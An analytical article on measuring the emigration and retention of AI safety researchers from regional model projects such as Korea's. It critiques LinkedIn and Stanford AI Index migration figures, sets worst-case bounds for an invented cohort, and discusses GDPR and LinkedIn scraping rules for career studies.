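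The 11,000 are everyone abroad in 2024, including people who left in 2012 and never came back. "Korean" also seems to mean anyone who has worked in Korea, whatever their citizenship. An Indian engineer who spent two years at Samsung and then moved to Singapore could be counted. A Korean who went straight from a university in Seoul to a doctorate and a job in California would probably be missing, although a Korean model project might well have wanted to hire her.

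Net outflow, the number of people who leave in a year minus the number who arrive, is a better measure of current migration. Korea had a net outflow of AI workers every year from 2010 to 2024 except 2020. Over the same period, the number of AI workers in Korea more than doubled from 27,000. New graduates and people who learned AI skills on the job must have added far more workers than emigration removed, though some of the growth may come from people who only added a skill to their profile.

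The study also found that 1.4% of AI workers who changed jobs in 2024 moved abroad, compared with 0.8% of other workers, according to *"They Might All Be Lost Abroad"* in The Asia Business Daily. Even if all 57,000 AI workers had changed jobs once that year, about 800 would have gone abroad, and the real number was probably much lower.

Park and colleagues estimate that AI skills raise the probability of working abroad by 27 percentage points. This is hard to interpret because only 16% of AI workers are abroad, so the share would be below zero without those skills. The estimate may be a relative increase of 27%, or it may refer to something other than where people worked in 2024.

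None of these figures would show the loss of a safety team. If 40 safety researchers left Korea together, the number of AI workers abroad would rise from 11,000 to 11,040, and the share would still round to 16%.

### A net outflow of 0.36, but per what?

Korean newspapers often quote another figure, a net outflow of 0.36 per 10,000 LinkedIn members, but some misstate the unit. The Korea Times (2025) gave it correctly in April 2025. In June 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *"The More Capable, the More They Leave"* covered a Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry report that ranked Korea 35th of 38 OECD countries, with a net outflow of 0.36 per 10,000 people. A later article in the same newspaper gave 0.36 per 100,000.

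The figure comes from a chart in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), and is based on LinkedIn data. It is the number of members with AI skills or AI jobs who moved to a country, minus the number who left, divided by all LinkedIn members in that country, not just those with AI skills or jobs.

The number of people depends heavily on the unit. Based on NapoleonCat's counts for 2023 and 2026, LinkedIn had roughly five million members in Korea at the end of 2024.

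| How a reader might understand 0.36 | Net loss in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Per 10,000 LinkedIn members (correct) | about 180 people |
| Per 100,000 LinkedIn members | about 18 |
| Per 10,000 residents | about 1,900 |
| Per 100,000 residents | about 190 |

The last version has both the wrong multiple and the wrong population, but the errors almost cancel out.

The index was −0.30 in 2023 and −0.36 in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives −0.35 for 2025. Among five million LinkedIn members, the change from 2023 to 2024 amounts to about 30 people. That is weak evidence that Korea's brain drain is getting worse, especially since the 2025 edition advises particular caution with LinkedIn data on Korea.

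### Does low pay drive people away?

Park and colleagues found that AI skills raised pay by about 6% in Korea in 2024. The premium was about 25% in the United States, 18% in Canada, and 15% in the United Kingdom, France and Australia. Oh Samil, a co-author, told reporters that relatively low pay is one of the main reasons Korea's core AI talent goes abroad.

The figures fit that explanation only loosely. The table below sets the premiums beside LinkedIn's migration figures for 2024.

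| Country | Wage premium for AI skills | Net AI migration per 10,000 LinkedIn members, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 25% | +1.07 |
| Canada | 18% | +0.95 |
| Australia | about 15% | +1.48 |
| United Kingdom | about 15% | +0.55 |
| France | about 15% | +0.34 |
| South Korea | about 6% | −0.36 |

Korea has the lowest pay premium and is the only one of the six countries with a net outflow. But Australia gained more people per member than the United States, even though its premium is much lower. It also gained over four times as many per member as France, which has the same premium. Six countries are also too few to separate the effect of pay from other differences, such as language, visa rules and the number of large AI labs.

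The premium also doesn't measure how much someone would gain by moving, because it compares AI workers with other workers in the same country. Suppose other workers earn 100 in Korea and 150 in the United States. With premiums of 6% and 25%, an AI worker would earn 106 in Korea and 187.5 in the United States, so moving would raise her pay by 77%. If the American premium were also only 6%, she would still gain 50%. Here, the general wage difference matters more than the premium for AI skills.

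Korea's low pay premium for AI workers could be partly a result of departures, as well as a cause of them. If Korea had ten AI workers, nine earning 104 and one earning 124, while other workers earned 100, the AI workers would earn 106 on average, a premium of 6%. If the best-paid one then moved to California, the premium among those who remained would fall to 4%, although no employer had cut anyone's pay.

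The 6% figure is uncertain because the salaries in the profile data are estimates. Small and medium-sized Korean companies reported that they pay AI workers 13.8% extra, more than twice the figure from the profiles, and would be willing to pay 18.2%. A measure of salary could also miss stock options entirely, and Upstage's reported offer to the LG researcher consisted largely of options.

According to ZUM News, the premium was also low for deep learning, the skill most relevant to building language models. The study has no category for safety work, so we can't tell whether the premium is low there too. The current data show only a correlation between pay and departures, though it would be surprising if pay made no difference at all. Showing that pay causes departures would require following similar researchers whose pay rose by different amounts and seeing who left.

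### Thinking about leaving

In a Bank of Korea survey from November 2025, 42.9% of science and technology staff in Korea said they were considering moving abroad within three years. The survey covered many fields besides AI and did not single out safety researchers.

If the same share of Korea's 57,000 AI workers actually left, about 24,000 people would go in three years, more than twice the number who were abroad in 2024. The highest estimate the job-change data support is about 800 departures a year, or 2,400 in three years, which is around 4% of the workforce. A count of job changes might miss people who leave to study, but they are unlikely to account for much of the gap.

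Considering a move can mean anything from reading a job advert to having a signed contract. The survey is still useful to employers, since people who are thinking about leaving are presumably easier to recruit. A regional project could ask its own staff whether they have applied for a job abroad in the past year, which is closer to leaving than just being willing to go. Comparing their answers with where they worked three years later would show how well the answers predict departures.

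### What Stanford counted in India, the UAE and the United States

The 2026 edition of Stanford's report has two migration series that are easy to confuse. One continues the LinkedIn figures, and the other uses data from Zeki, a company that tracks what the report calls top AI authors and inventors. Zeki has identified about 658,000 people in 21 countries, excluding China, who have contributed to AI research, data repositories or new models. That could include a named author of the Apertus report, but probably not someone who localised safety tests in Khmer without a public credit.

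**India.** Stanford HAI reports that India had the largest net outflow of authors and inventors in 2025, at −16.92. This is a number of people, given as a 12-month rolling average, not a percentage or a rate per 10,000. Multiplying each country's published value by twelve gives a whole number, within rounding, so the values are almost certainly averages of monthly counts. India's figure would then correspond to a net loss of 203 people over the year.

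India's loss is the largest mainly because it is a large country. It lost about 0.4% of its roughly 50,000 authors and inventors, much the same share as Korea, which had a net loss of 21 from a group of about 6,000.

Another chapter of the same report describes India as moving from a net exporter to a net absorber of talent. In the LinkedIn series, India still has a net outflow, but it shrank from 1.55 per 10,000 members in 2024 to 1.28 in 2025, which is consistent with a move in that direction.

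**The United Arab Emirates** ranks second in the world for net inflow in the LinkedIn series, with 4.40 per 10,000 members in 2025, behind Luxembourg with 5.23. A second chart in the same chapter shows the same ranking but gives 2025 figures of 6.52 for the UAE and 7.76 for Luxembourg, so anyone quoting a figure needs to specify the chart. In Zeki's data, the UAE gained 31 authors and inventors over the year, fewer than the United States, the United Kingdom or Saudi Arabia.

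**The United States.** The report's best-known migration figure is an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. The figure appears to come from Zeki's data, which includes engineers who release models or datasets as well as academics. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary of the report, calls the people counted "AI scholars", which suggests only academics.

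The report also says that the number fell by 80% in the last year. The two percentages imply that for every 100 people who moved in 2017, 55 moved in 2024 and 11 in 2025, so about half of the fall since 2017 happened in the last year. A delay in the data could explain some of that last drop, and a policy change could also have had a sudden effect.

Even after this fall, more authors and inventors moved to the United States than left it. The net gain was 26.0 a month in 2025, or 312 people over the year, down from a peak of 324.6 a month in 2022.

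The drop in arrivals in the United States may partly reflect regional projects keeping more of their staff. Stanford HAI found that international moves had slowed in both directions and suggests that people are increasingly staying in their own country or region. But the drop doesn't show that the projects are losing fewer people to frontier labs, because those labs also hire through their offices abroad and make up only a small part of the American job market.

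### Why the sources seem to disagree

The two Stanford series show different results for the countries that host regional projects. The table shows Zeki's monthly averages converted to yearly totals, and LinkedIn figures from the chart that covers all the countries.

| Country | Authors and inventors, net change in 2025 | As a share of those in the country | Net AI migration per 10,000 LinkedIn members, 2025 |
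|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | −21 | −0.4% | −0.35 |
| Singapore | −31 | −0.5% | +0.90 |
| Switzerland | +3 | +0.03% | +2.45 |
| United Arab Emirates | +31 | +1.0% | +6.52 |
| India | −203 | −0.4% | −1.28 |

Singapore, the home of SEA-LION, has a net loss of people in Zeki's data and a net gain in LinkedIn's. Both results could be right because the two sources count different groups. LinkedIn's series includes anyone with AI skills, such as a bank's data scientist who transfers to its Singapore office. Zeki's group is smaller and more focused on research, so it is probably closer to the staff of a model project. However, Singapore's net loss is only 31 people out of about 6,600, so correcting a few dozen missing or incorrect records could turn it into a gain. Germany has the same split, with a net loss of 29 authors and inventors in Zeki's data but a net gain on LinkedIn. The number of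 deep learning specialists in Germany also rose in interface's profile data.

Boston Consulting Group's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), which counts all highly skilled workers, found that about 357,000 left India and 132,000 arrived. The net loss of 225,000 is about a thousand times the loss in Zeki's data. The report also found that the number of highly skilled people moving to the United States was still growing, despite tighter immigration policy. This doesn't contradict Stanford's 89% fall, because most highly skilled migrants are nurses, accountants, engineers and others who have never published AI research.

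A country's total also doesn't show what happens to one team. The UAE's net gain of 31 authors and inventors could consist of 60 arrivals and 29 departures, and those departures could include a whole model team of 14, the number of people who wrote the November 2023 paper on Falcon. Conversely, Korea could keep losing AI workers while every safety researcher at LG stayed. One LG researcher did leave, but he went to Upstage, another Korean company, so no migration statistic would include him.

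Zeki's series is probably the most relevant of these to a government that wants to know about its own project, because it at least counts people who build or study AI. The government would still need the team members' names to learn anything about them.

### Korea's plan for 2027 to 2030

South Korea plans a programme for top AI researchers from 2027 to 2030, as part of a wider government effort to attract them. The number of awards or the amount spent would show only that the programme took place. Employers may also decline the money, as most companies in the national model contest did with the recruitment funds.

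The national migration index would be a poor test of the programme, because it can improve even if nobody changes their mind about leaving. If Korea has a net loss of 180 people and five million LinkedIn members, the index is −0.36. If membership grows to six million and the net loss stays at 180, the index improves to −0.30, which a minister could present as a success.

High retention among the funded researchers wouldn't show that the programme works either, because researchers who apply for Korean funding may already want to stay. The best comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed out. Suppose the programme supports 50 people and 45 are still in Korea two years later. If 44 out of 50 of those applicants also stayed, the programme probably made little difference. If only 35 did, the evidence that it helped would be much stronger.

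The government would therefore need to keep a list of all applicants, including the unsuccessful ones, and record where each worked before the first awards in 2027. It would have to check again after the funding ends in 2030, since some people may stay only as long as the money lasts. It would also need to separately count researchers who come from abroad, because a programme could attract newcomers without persuading anyone already in Korea to stay.

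Even a programme that keeps people in the country could weaken a model project, for instance if an award drew a safety researcher from LG to a university in Seoul. The records should therefore include each person's employer and research topic as well as their country.

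## What can these data not reveal, and what would a better study need?

Even a government with a complete list of a project's safety researchers would lose track of some of them, as the analyst did with 16 of the 40 people in the invented cohort. Those 16 probably differ from the other 24, because a person's next job affects how many records they leave.

### The 16 people nobody found

Researchers who join secretive companies leave few public records, and those who give up research to teach mathematics or look after a parent may leave none. Those who stay on an open project are the easiest to find, since the next model report will probably list them.

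Suppose frontier labs employ 12 of the 40, or 30%. The analyst finds only four of those 12, because the labs are secretive, but finds 20 of the other 28. The traced group then has the same makeup as the one in the example, with four of 24 people at frontier labs, so the analyst reports 17% instead of the true 30%.

The 17% figure could also be too high. Some frontier labs publish a lot of safety research under the researchers' names, so their staff may be easier to trace than those of a telecoms company in Jakarta that publishes nothing. If the four people found at frontier labs are the only ones there, the true share is 10%. The traced people's records can't show whether 17% is too high or too low.

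The analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest possible frontier-lab shares by assuming first that none of the 16 works at a frontier lab, then that all of them do.

| Share of the cohort | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Still on the project | 10/40 = 25% | 26/40 = 65% |
| Still in the country | 22/40 = 55% | 38/40 = 95% |
| At the national safety institute | 2/40 = 5% | 18/40 = 45% |
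| At frontier labs | 4/40 = 10% | 20/40 = 50% |

These worst-case ranges require no assumptions about the missing people, but each is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the cohort is untraced. Tracing one more person narrows every range by 2.5 points, so an extra week of searching may help more than any statistical correction.

Some of the extremes can't occur together. For example, the 16 can't all be at frontier labs and still be on the project. But if all 16 worked in the labs' local offices, frontier labs could employ half the cohort while 95% of it was still in the country.

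An analyst could narrow the retention estimate without knowing where anyone went. If none of the 16 appears in the project's newest model report, most of them have probably left, and project retention is likely to be much closer to 25% than to 65%.

A reader who finds "10% to 50%" unhelpful can work out what a particular answer would require. For frontier labs to employ a quarter of the cohort, six of the 16 missing people would have to work at one. That is 38% of the missing people, more than twice the rate among those traced. Whether this is plausible is a matter of judgement, but the assumption is explicit.

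### The uncertainty of small numbers

Even if the 24 traced people were a random sample, chance alone could have made the result higher or lower. The Wilson method gives a range for this that works reasonably well in small samples. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of people and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

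For four people out of 24, the Wilson range is about 7% to 36%. The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 2% to 32%, but it is unreliable when counts are very small. If none of the 24 had gone to a frontier lab, this formula would give 0% to 0%, as if such a move were impossible. The Wilson range would be 0% to 14%.

The lower limit of 7% is below the 10% of the cohort that the analyst has already confirmed at frontier labs because the interval describes the chance that a researcher of this kind ends up at such a lab, not the share of these 40 people who did. It treats the 24 as draws from a much larger group.

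The Wilson interval also doesn't account for the missing people. Its formula uses only the numbers 4 and 24, so the result would be the same whether the analyst had failed to find 16 people or 1,600. In a study ten times as large, with 400 people, 240 of them traced and 40 of those at frontier labs, the interval would shrink to between 12% and 22%, but the worst-case bounds would still be 10% and 50%. If the true share were 30%, as in the secretive-labs example, the larger study would look more precise, but its interval would exclude the right answer. A study should therefore report the bounds as well as the interval.

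### What a complete career record would leave out

If the analyst found all 40 people and knew every employer, job title and date, they could calculate the exact retention rates but not explain why anyone left.

In the LG dispute, for example, the researcher's own reasons never became public. In a less dramatic and more typical case, a SEA-LION tester might join a lab in London because her partner has found work there, and her record would look the same as if she had gone for the money. Exit interviews could help, but people who need a reference tend to give their old employer a polite reason. It would be better for someone outside the project to interview them about six months after they leave. The interviewer should also talk to people who stayed, including any who turned down an offer. If most of them complain about pay as well, low pay alone can't explain why the others left.

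A record may not show whether the new work is safety work either. A survey could ask people what share of their working time in the past month they spent preventing, testing for or studying harmful model behaviour. A share is more useful than a yes or no because many people on regional projects only ever did safety work part-time, and a yes or no would miss a change from 20% on Apertus to 50% at a bank. People who have signed confidentiality agreements can also give a percentage more easily than a project description.

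The effect of a researcher's departure on her old team depends heavily on what she leaves behind. For example, she may have written the Khmer safety tests alone and be the only one who knows why some questions were excluded. If she wrote the reasons down, a colleague can extend the tests, but otherwise the team may have to start again. Kim contrasts general methods that anyone can learn from papers with the experimental results and internal evaluation materials that companies want to protect. For a safety team, those evaluation materials may matter most. Project records can show who last changed each test and whether anyone else has run it since. A team could also ask a colleague to repeat the evaluation without her help, ideally before she leaves.

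A researcher who leaves Apertus might still answer her old colleagues' questions every week, or she might never speak to them again. Joint papers and contributions to public code would reveal some of this help, but phone calls leave no public record. A survey should ask both her and her former team about it, since people may overestimate how useful they have been.

It is hardest to establish whether a safety researcher would have left anyway. A doctoral student whose contract ends in June, for example, will leave then whoever hires her next. The departure rate among colleagues on the same project who don't work on safety gives a rough baseline. Suppose 12 of 40 safety researchers (30%) and 33 of 120 colleagues (27.5%) leave within two years. At the colleagues' rate, 11 safety researchers would have left instead of 12, so there would be little reason to think safety staff are especially likely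 to leave. The colleagues should have similar contracts and seniority, or the comparison may mostly reflect differences between students and permanent staff.

Such a comparison doesn't show whether a frontier lab's offer caused a particular departure, because the lab may be hiring the colleagues too. It also doesn't show what would have happened without the project. If a student worked on Apertus for two years before moving to California, but would otherwise have moved right after her master's degree, the project kept her in Switzerland for two extra years, even though her departure looks like a loss to the country.

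### What the law says about public profiles

Collecting this evidence means keeping files on named people, most of whom never agreed to take part. The main EU law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It applies to organisations based in the EU even when the people they study live elsewhere, so a Berlin institute that follows AI Singapore's former staff has to comply. Switzerland, Singapore and South Korea have privacy laws of their own.

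Information that someone has put on a public profile is still personal data. Under Article 14 of the GDPR, anyone who obtains such data from a source other than that person must tell them who is collecting it, for what purpose and on what legal basis, where it came from, and how long it will be kept. This applies even if the data was bought from a company. The notice is normally due within a month, and an analyst who copies details from 40 public profiles should expect to send 40 notices.

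The GDPR makes some of this easier for scientific research. The fullest explanation is the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which the European Data Protection Board, a body of European privacy regulators, put out for consultation in April. It lists six signs of genuine research:

- a systematic method
- ethical standards
- results that others can check
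- independence
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute something new to science

An organisation can presume that its project counts as research if the project meets all six, and otherwise has to justify the claim. Companies can qualify as well as universities. But the guidelines exclude a retailer's analysis of its customers for marketing, and they would probably exclude a frontier lab's private list of people to recruit from SEA-LION for similar reasons.

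Genuine research doesn't always need consent. Many private organisations could rely on "legitimate interest", which means weighing the study's value against its effect on the people in it and what those people could reasonably expect. A public university would more likely need a law that gives it the task of doing research.

The duty to inform has an exception for cases where contacting people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB interprets it narrowly. The EDPB's examples include national registries with many outdated addresses and datasets more than ten years old. Interface's study of 1.6 million AI workers might qualify, but a study of 40 people whose employers and papers are known probably would not, except for anyone whose contact details the analyst has seriously tried and failed to find. Even then, the analyst should publish a notice, for instance on the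 study's website.

Another exception applies when informing people would seriously impair the research. It is hard to argue that secrecy is strictly necessary here. Some people may hide their profiles once they know about the study, but few will turn down a job because of it.

People in the study can ask the analyst to delete their data. The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a factsheet on the guidelines, describes a study of how an open-source program developed. A developer who had changed their first name asked the institute to erase the old one, and the institute could refuse because altering the record would seriously impair the research. An analyst studying retention might similarly argue that deleting the people who left would distort the rate. The analyst could also honour the request and count the person as withdrawn. In a cohort of 40, that would widen each worst-case range by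 2.5 points, which seems a small loss of precision.

The rules on publishing names are stricter. According to the EDPB, publishing directly identifiable data is normally appropriate only in certain fields, such as political science research on politicians, or with the person's consent. A junior engineer who once tested a model for toxic answers is not a public figure like a politician.

**The GDPR's rules on research may change.** In November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed a definition of scientific research that includes research that also serves a commercial interest. The two members of the European Parliament leading work on the proposal disagree about the definition. Aura Salla wants one based on the OECD's template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand would limit it to autonomous work in the public interest (Wyber, 2026,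 *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). Under Kaljurand's version, a career study by a data company might no longer qualify for the GDPR's research provisions, but one by a university probably would.

The member states settled their position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data, which would still cover public career histories. On 27 November, Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* still called for changes to the definition of research ahead of negotiations. A study that starts in 2027 should therefore plan for the current rules and check them again before each round of data collection.

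### KASPR and LinkedIn

The French privacy regulator, CNIL, fined the company KASPR €240,000 on 5 December 2024 for collecting data from LinkedIn. KASPR sold a browser extension that gave customers the contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visited, and its database held about 160 million contacts (CNIL, *Data scraping*, 2024).

CNIL found four breaches. KASPR had collected contact details that users had chosen to show only to their own connections and their connections' contacts. For the first four years it did not tell people it was collecting their details, and then it told them only in English. When people asked where it had found their details, it said only that the sources were public, although it knew the names of some of those sources.

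The fourth breach, which concerned how long KASPR kept data, is the closest to what a career study does. The company kept contact details for five years after each update, usually prompted by a job change, so a person who changed jobs every four years could have stayed in the database indefinitely. A cohort study also updates its records when people change jobs, so it needs a fixed end date for keeping the data.

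The fine came to less than a fifth of a cent per contact, but the other consequences for the business were probably worse. CNIL's *Closure of the order issued against KASPR* (2026) reports that the company chose to delete its database and stop collecting data from LinkedIn altogether, which avoided a further penalty of €10,000 a day.

The case doesn't make every use of LinkedIn unlawful. KASPR was selling contact details, which is very different from calculating a retention rate, and CNIL treated collecting details that users had left visible to everyone as lawful. But it objected to how long KASPR kept even those details.

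LinkedIn's terms are stricter than that. The LinkedIn (2020) user agreement, which took effect in January 2020, bans using software "or any other means or processes" to scrape the site or copy profiles. *LinkedIn User Agreement*, a page on the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, quotes nearly the same clause. The 2020 agreement also forbids members to copy or use information from the site without LinkedIn's consent, even if they got it through a third party. Read literally, this could cover an analyst who types 40 job titles into a spreadsheet. LinkedIn seems unlikely to pursue anyone for that, but a university's lawyers may still ask about it.

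LinkedIn's lawsuits have been against large commercial operations. Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn's War Against Bot Scrapers Ramps Up as AI Gets Smarter* (2025) reports that one data seller, Proxycurl, shut down in July 2025 instead of fighting LinkedIn in court. That October, LinkedIn sued another, ProAPIs, accusing it of creating millions of fake accounts. An earlier dispute involved hiQ Labs, which sold predictions of which employees were likely to leave their company. American courts found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, but they never clearly settled which kinds of scraping are illegal. A lawyer who once represented hiQ's side told Bloomberg that platforms have a stronger case when a scraper has got past a login, so analysts have a reason to prefer personal websites and staff pages that anyone can read without an account.

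European researchers may also be able to request LinkedIn data under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that lets qualifying researchers ask large online platforms for publicly accessible data. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, has offered training on how to apply for LinkedIn's data. But European Commission (2025) guidance limits this access to research on "systemic risks", meaning harms that platforms may cause, such as harm to public debate or fundamental rights. A study of safety researchers' careers would be hard to fit into that category.

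### How a count can identify someone

Removing names from a table doesn't make it anonymous if readers can work out who is in it. Suppose a study published a row saying that one post-training researcher had moved from LG to Upstage in 2026. A reader could look for names that appear in both companies' public contributor lists. If there were only one, the reader would know who the row described. If there were three, a profile or conference biography might rule out two of them.

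The danger is greater if the table also contains survey answers, which might show that the person left because of a bad manager or now spends no time on safety. The contributor lists don't contain this information, but combining them with the table would link it to a real person.

Miscoding someone's new work from a vague job title could have serious consequences for that person, because a former employer could use the study's description as evidence in a dispute like LG's. Kim reports that LG brought both of its court cases against the individual who had left, not the new employer. Before suing its former executive, LG had also asked KT not to hire him.

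A common precaution is to hide small counts, such as those below five. In the invented cohort of 40, this would hide the two people at the national safety institute and the four at frontier labs. But a reader who knows the total can subtract the ten people on the project, the eight at other domestic employers and the 16 untraced, which leaves six. Since both hidden counts are below five, they must be two and four, three and three, or four and two. If the study had hidden only the institute's count, the reader could have worked it out exactly.

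Merging the two categories into "institutes and frontier labs: 6" would protect privacy, but it would also hide how many people went to each, which is what most readers want to know. For a single small team, privacy and usefulness conflict. It helps to combine several projects in one table, which makes the counts larger, and to leave survey answers out of any table that groups people by employer.

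Percentages can reveal as much as counts. If a study reported that 100% of those who joined the institute had left because of pay, anyone who knew who had joined would know each person's reason. The two people at the institute could also work out each other's answers from a published average.

### A better study

An independent university team would be well placed to run the study, provided it had ethical review and took no funding from employers competing to hire these researchers. Before looking up anyone's current job, the team would finalize the cohort from public records and publish its criteria, its list of frontier labs and the date it would delete the names.

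A better study would also compare safety researchers with colleagues on the same projects who don't work on safety, matched by contract type and seniority. The team would then write to everyone in both groups to meet the duty to inform and to ask for a private email address that will still work if they change employers.

The researchers would check where people were after one, three and five years. If the cohort started in January 2027, the first results would be for January 2028 and the last for January 2032. They would look again six months after each date to catch late updates. At an hour per person for each check, following 40 safety researchers and 40 colleagues would take 240 hours, which is manageable for a small team.

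At each check, they would code employer, country, sector and topic separately and look for at least two independent sources for every change. A conference biography and a news article that copied it would count as one source. The table shows a possible record for an invented researcher who moved from Singapore to London.

| | At the start | After one year | Sources | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
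| Employer | AI Singapore | A national safety institute | Staff page, survey | Confirmed |
| Country | Singapore | United Kingdom | Recent paper, survey | Confirmed |
| Sector | Public | Public | Staff page, survey | Confirmed |
| Topic | Khmer safety tests | Safety work, about 60% of her time | Survey only | Probable |

Requiring two sources for every move would make the missing-data problem worse, because people at secretive employers are the least likely to have two. It is better to mark moves with only one source as "probable" and calculate the results with and without them.

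The alumni survey would be voluntary and would cover what the public record can't show, such as people's main reason for leaving, time spent on safety, and any help they still give their old team. Respondents would also report whether they had other offers and whether they would have left without the one they took. People who stayed would get a similar version.

The survey will also miss some people. If 20 of 40 respond and 14 say they are unhappy with their pay, that is 70% of respondents, but the share of the whole cohort could be from 35% to 85%. The team should publish those bounds beside the headline figure. It should also publish bounds for the share of people who went to each destination, along with the number of untraced people in each group.

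One project would be too small for most comparisons. A study with 40 people in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 20% versus 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect 20% versus 30% with the same probability, it would need about 290 people in each group, or more than seven projects with 40 safety researchers each. Few regional projects are likely to have that many. Several teams would therefore have to use the same definitions and dates, so that someone could combine their results without publishing small counts.
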